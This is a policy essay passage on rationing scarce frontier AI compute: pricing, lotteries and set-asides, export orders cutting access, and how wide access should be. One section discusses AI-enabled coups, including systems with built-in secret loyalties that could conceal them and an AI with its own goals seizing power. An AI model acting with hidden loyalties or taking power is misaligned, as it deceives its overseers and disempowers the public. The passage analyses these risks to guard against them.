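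The performance of Chinese developers suggests that extra compute has diminishing returns. In August 2026 Dylan Patel estimated that the leading Chinese developers, apart from ByteDance, had at most 200 megawatts of compute each. He expected Anthropic to have more than 5,000 by the end of the year, at least 25 times as much. Yet in the spring Leicht estimated that developers such as DeepSeek were only six to nine months behind the best models. But Leicht attributes part of their success to distillation from American models, so they might fall further behind if American developers stopped it.

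How rationing affects users depends largely on whether they are competing with one another. In Anthropic's web-research tests, more than doubling the cost raised accuracy by only four percentage points. A hospital that could afford the more expensive setup would gain little over one that could not. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) similarly suggests that where gains taper off, a good-enough tier may serve most basic uses.

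A trading firm with slightly better answers than its rivals may take most of the profit. Dylan Patel said that Jane Street, a trading firm that sponsors the podcast he was speaking on, had an exclusive contract for a very fast version of GPT-5.6. He thinks Jane Street makes far more from the tokens it buys than AI companies make from selling them. That is an outsider's guess, but the firm presumably wouldn't want exclusivity if it didn't matter whether its rivals had access too.

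Science is probably somewhere in between. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) finds that research combining AI with supercomputers is strongly associated with frontier discoveries. This association doesn't establish that large users gain proportionally more, since the best laboratories also find it easier to get computing time. The paper also reports that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power in April 2025, and China about 15%.

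Compounding therefore seems likely where claimants compete for the same prize, and much less likely where each wants an answer for its own sake. It also depends on who collects the gains. In the auction from the ten-run example, the trading firm pays $10m for runs worth $250m to it, and the drug company pays $10m for runs worth $150m. Both can spend the difference on the next system. If the health ministry received runs, most of the benefit would go to people who avoided an infection, and little to the ministry's budget. Repeated sales favour claimants who can turn the benefits into money, even when others would do more good.

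### Who can misuse the mechanism

The operator can help its friends under any rationing rule, but the rules differ in how easy this is and whether anyone would find out.

| Mechanism | How the operator could favour friends | Who must see the questions | Ease of reversing a decision | Whether outsiders would notice abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Private discounts or exclusive contracts | Nobody | Prices change quickly, but sold runs are hard to take back | Only if it publishes every sale |
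| Queue with caps | Move a request forward or raise one user's cap | Nobody | Very easy | Users see their own limits, but not other people's |
| Lottery | Write convenient eligibility rules or rig the draw | Nobody, unless reviewers screen requests | Hard without discrediting the draw | Likely, if the entry list and draw are public |
| Officials | Choose them | Reviewers | Easy before the run starts | Unlikely, since most requests fail anyway |
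| Set-aside | Define the group to include them | Someone who checks eligibility | Hard once a group depends on its reserve | Likely, if it publishes the cutoffs |
| Equal share | Give them faster service or a better model | Nobody | Hard, because holders see a share as their property | Likely for the amount, unlikely for the quality |

The third column concerns only what the rule requires. A company that checks requests for safety may read some of them under any rule.

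A public lottery leaves the least room for favouritism, provided somebody independent sets the entry conditions, and allocation by officials leaves the most. An auction gives its operator little discretion if the operator publishes the bids and results, but a private negotiation with a large customer is hardly more open than a committee's decision. The conflict of interest is worse when the operator also wants the compute, as a developer does whenever it decides how many runs to keep for its own research.

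A provider that can quickly reverse its rationing decisions can correct a badly chosen cap overnight, but it can just as quickly withdraw access from a newspaper that has criticised it. Tradable shares of compute with legal protection would prevent this, though they would also make early mistakes harder to fix.

Officials can quickly change who has access to AI models. In June 2026, only days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department issued an order that led the company to switch off both models for everyone (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States (The Business Times, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*, 2026).

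The US order restricting access to Anthropic's Mythos affected some users more than others. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept their access to the preview version. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Two weeks after the order, Washington allowed Anthropic to supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Everyone else waited a few more days for access.

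Officials who can decide which firms to trust during a security scare could also decide which firms get compute during a chip shortage. The quick reversal limited the harm in this case, but most of the people affected could not vote for or against the government that made the decision.

### Countries cut off from the newest systems

Leicht had predicted something similar a few weeks earlier. A new model might go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American firms, and then to companies that passed strict checks. Other people and governments would get limited products built on the model, and unrestricted access only once the next model had entered the same process.

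After the June order, American firms regained access first, as Leicht forecast. But Leicht expected some of these stages to take months, and the worldwide suspension lasted less than three weeks before Anthropic put Fable 5 back on general sale. One episode is not enough to show whether later models will follow the longer schedule.

Leicht also argues that foreign buyers would have little bargaining power, because an AI company short of chips gains little from serving a new country if it has to turn away other customers to do so. The US government might also make American firms the "buyers of first resort". Leicht compares this to the GAIN Act, a proposal to give American buyers first refusal on American chips. The government could then use foreign access as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations.

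*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes a "Compute North" of a few rich countries that have priority access to advanced chips and legal authority over them, while other countries have to rent. Poor countries would therefore be at a disadvantage even if every provider used a fair lottery, because a provider's government could override the result.

Leicht expects countries with the newest AI to become much richer and safer than the rest, and points out that uneven industrial revolutions have led to mass migration, renewed conflicts and unstable democracies. One proposed remedy is for allied countries to offer AI companies cheap energy for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to new models. If a company broke the agreement, the country could cut off the power.

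Anthropic has earned as much as $50m per megawatt. At that rate, a developer that lost a 100-megawatt site would lose up to $5bn a year in revenue, which is a strong reason to honour the contract. The threat of losing the site would not protect the country if the company had to obey an American order to end the country's access, though Leicht expects companies with large foreign investments to lobby against such orders. Cutting the power would then punish the company without restoring access. The proposal seems most promising for countries with plenty of spare energy, which excludes many of the poorest.

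### Exclusive access and seizures of power

The most serious concern is that a small group could use its access to take control of a country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI would remove an old protection against this. People who try to seize or keep power illegally have always needed help from soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. If AI systems can do those jobs, leaders no longer need to persuade so many people.

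Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could build AI systems that are loyal only to them, somebody could build a secret loyalty into a system that others trust, or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that are superhuman at strategy, cyberattacks and weapons design. Rationing most directly affects exclusive access. The most likely plotters are people who already hold power, such as heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

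One proposal for preventing exclusive access is for developers to share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies. Related proposals include rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and closer oversight of AI projects. A rationing scheme could share access by reserving some compute for institutions that check the powerful, such as a legislature, a court or an audit office. In the ten-run example, moving one run from the ministry to an audit office would reduce the best division's $900m by $80m. The auditors could use the run to look for hidden instructions in the government's software. They might need a different developer's system, since a system with a secret loyalty could conceal that loyalty.

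*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a general objection to arguments of this kind, which is that concentrated access does not by itself show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Many companies have dominated an industry without overthrowing a government, because courts, elections and competitors still constrained them.

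Davidson and colleagues give a partial answer, that correction fails when nobody whose cooperation matters can refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds a reason the change might last. A regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with copies of one perfectly loyal model, whereas human supporters can change their minds or grow old. The public also could not ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power if those who had seized power controlled it too.

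Replacing an army and a civil service would require enormous numbers of AI workers, so while compute is scarce, a group with enough for only a few long runs would still depend on people. But planning a coup or finding a way into military computers might take only a few runs. The danger in the first months is therefore more likely to come from superhuman advice to people who already command soldiers or officials than from a wholly automated government.

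In a comment on *AI-enabled coups* at LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, one reader argues that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with a great deal of control and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, it could then take power for itself. Limiting exclusive access might therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover as well as a human one.

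Limits on such power, like rules for rationing, are probably easier to agree on early. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government.

### Rival developers, open models and short shortages

Competition between developers limits what any one of them can do. A claimant refused by one can apply to another, and plotters inside one company would face rivals and governments with comparable systems. This check is strong as long as several developers have similar systems and some spare capacity, but it is much weaker against a government, which can give the same order to every company under its authority. It would also weaken if two companies came to control most of the world's compute, as Dylan Patel expects.

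Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, protect users against governments too, because nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a foreign ministry runs on its own chips. These models may trail the best by only a few months, which is close enough for most public services and for checking many of a developer's claims. But the ministry still needs chips and skilled staff. *Agentic Inequality* notes that these become the limiting factors once a model is freely available, so better-resourced users keep an advantage.

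A lag of a few months could also matter more if AI speeds up its own development. Dwarkesh Patel considers a period in which one year brings three to six years of progress at the normal pace. A six-month lag would then equal a lag of one and a half to three years today. He particularly worries that regulators might delay public releases while the developer kept using its newest model internally.

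Advantages gained during even a brief shortage could outlast it. Suppose the shortage in the compounding model lasts two rounds, after which both budgets grow at the same rate. The leader would keep its 67% of the money indefinitely. Its share would return to 60% only if the smaller buyer grew faster for a while, perhaps because its staff had learned to use scarce compute more efficiently.

Cheaper runs would help developers as well as their customers. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the effective number of AI workers at the leading companies, measured by how much work the systems could do, is growing about tenfold a year. If present trends continue, he estimates, a single company could have more of them by the end of the decade than there are people on Earth. If he is roughly right, ordinary users could have all the runs they wanted while the developer still had far more AI workers than any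 of them did.

### How widely to share

Wider access can also help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and this risk is much smaller when access is shared with a few institutions than with everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each institution with full access has an even chance of detecting and stopping an abuse of power by the developer, and a one-in-1,000 chance of misusing the system or letting someone steal its access. If the institutions act independently, ten of them would have a 99.9% chance of stopping the abuse and about a 1% chance of at least one misuse or theft. With 1,000 institutions, the chance of misuse or theft would rise to about 63%, while the chance of stopping the abuse could hardly improve.

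| Bodies with full access | Chance that none stops an abuse of power | Chance that at least one causes serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 63% |

The first few institutions with full access provide most of the protection, but each additional one adds to the danger. This favours giving full access to perhaps five or ten institutions and a version with safeguards to the public. The institutions' independence matters more than their exact number. Five agencies that answer to the same president might all ignore the same problem, in which case the chance that none of them acts would stay close to 50%.

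Fear of misuse can also lead developers to deny everyone else access. *Sam Altman voices fears* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Altman said he worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI, and that people frightened of its dangers might cause this by giving up too much liberty for safety. Altman runs one of those companies, OpenAI, which does not release its most powerful models for others to run. His concern is still reasonable, because a developer that calls a system too dangerous to share usually keeps using it.

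Institutions that are supposed to watch a developer or a government also need access that those they watch cannot take away. ENISA lost its access because of a decision made in Washington. A legislature that relied on a developer's goodwill could lose access as soon as it began investigating the developer. A contract with a second provider, or an open model running on the legislature's own computers, would at least let it finish the investigation.
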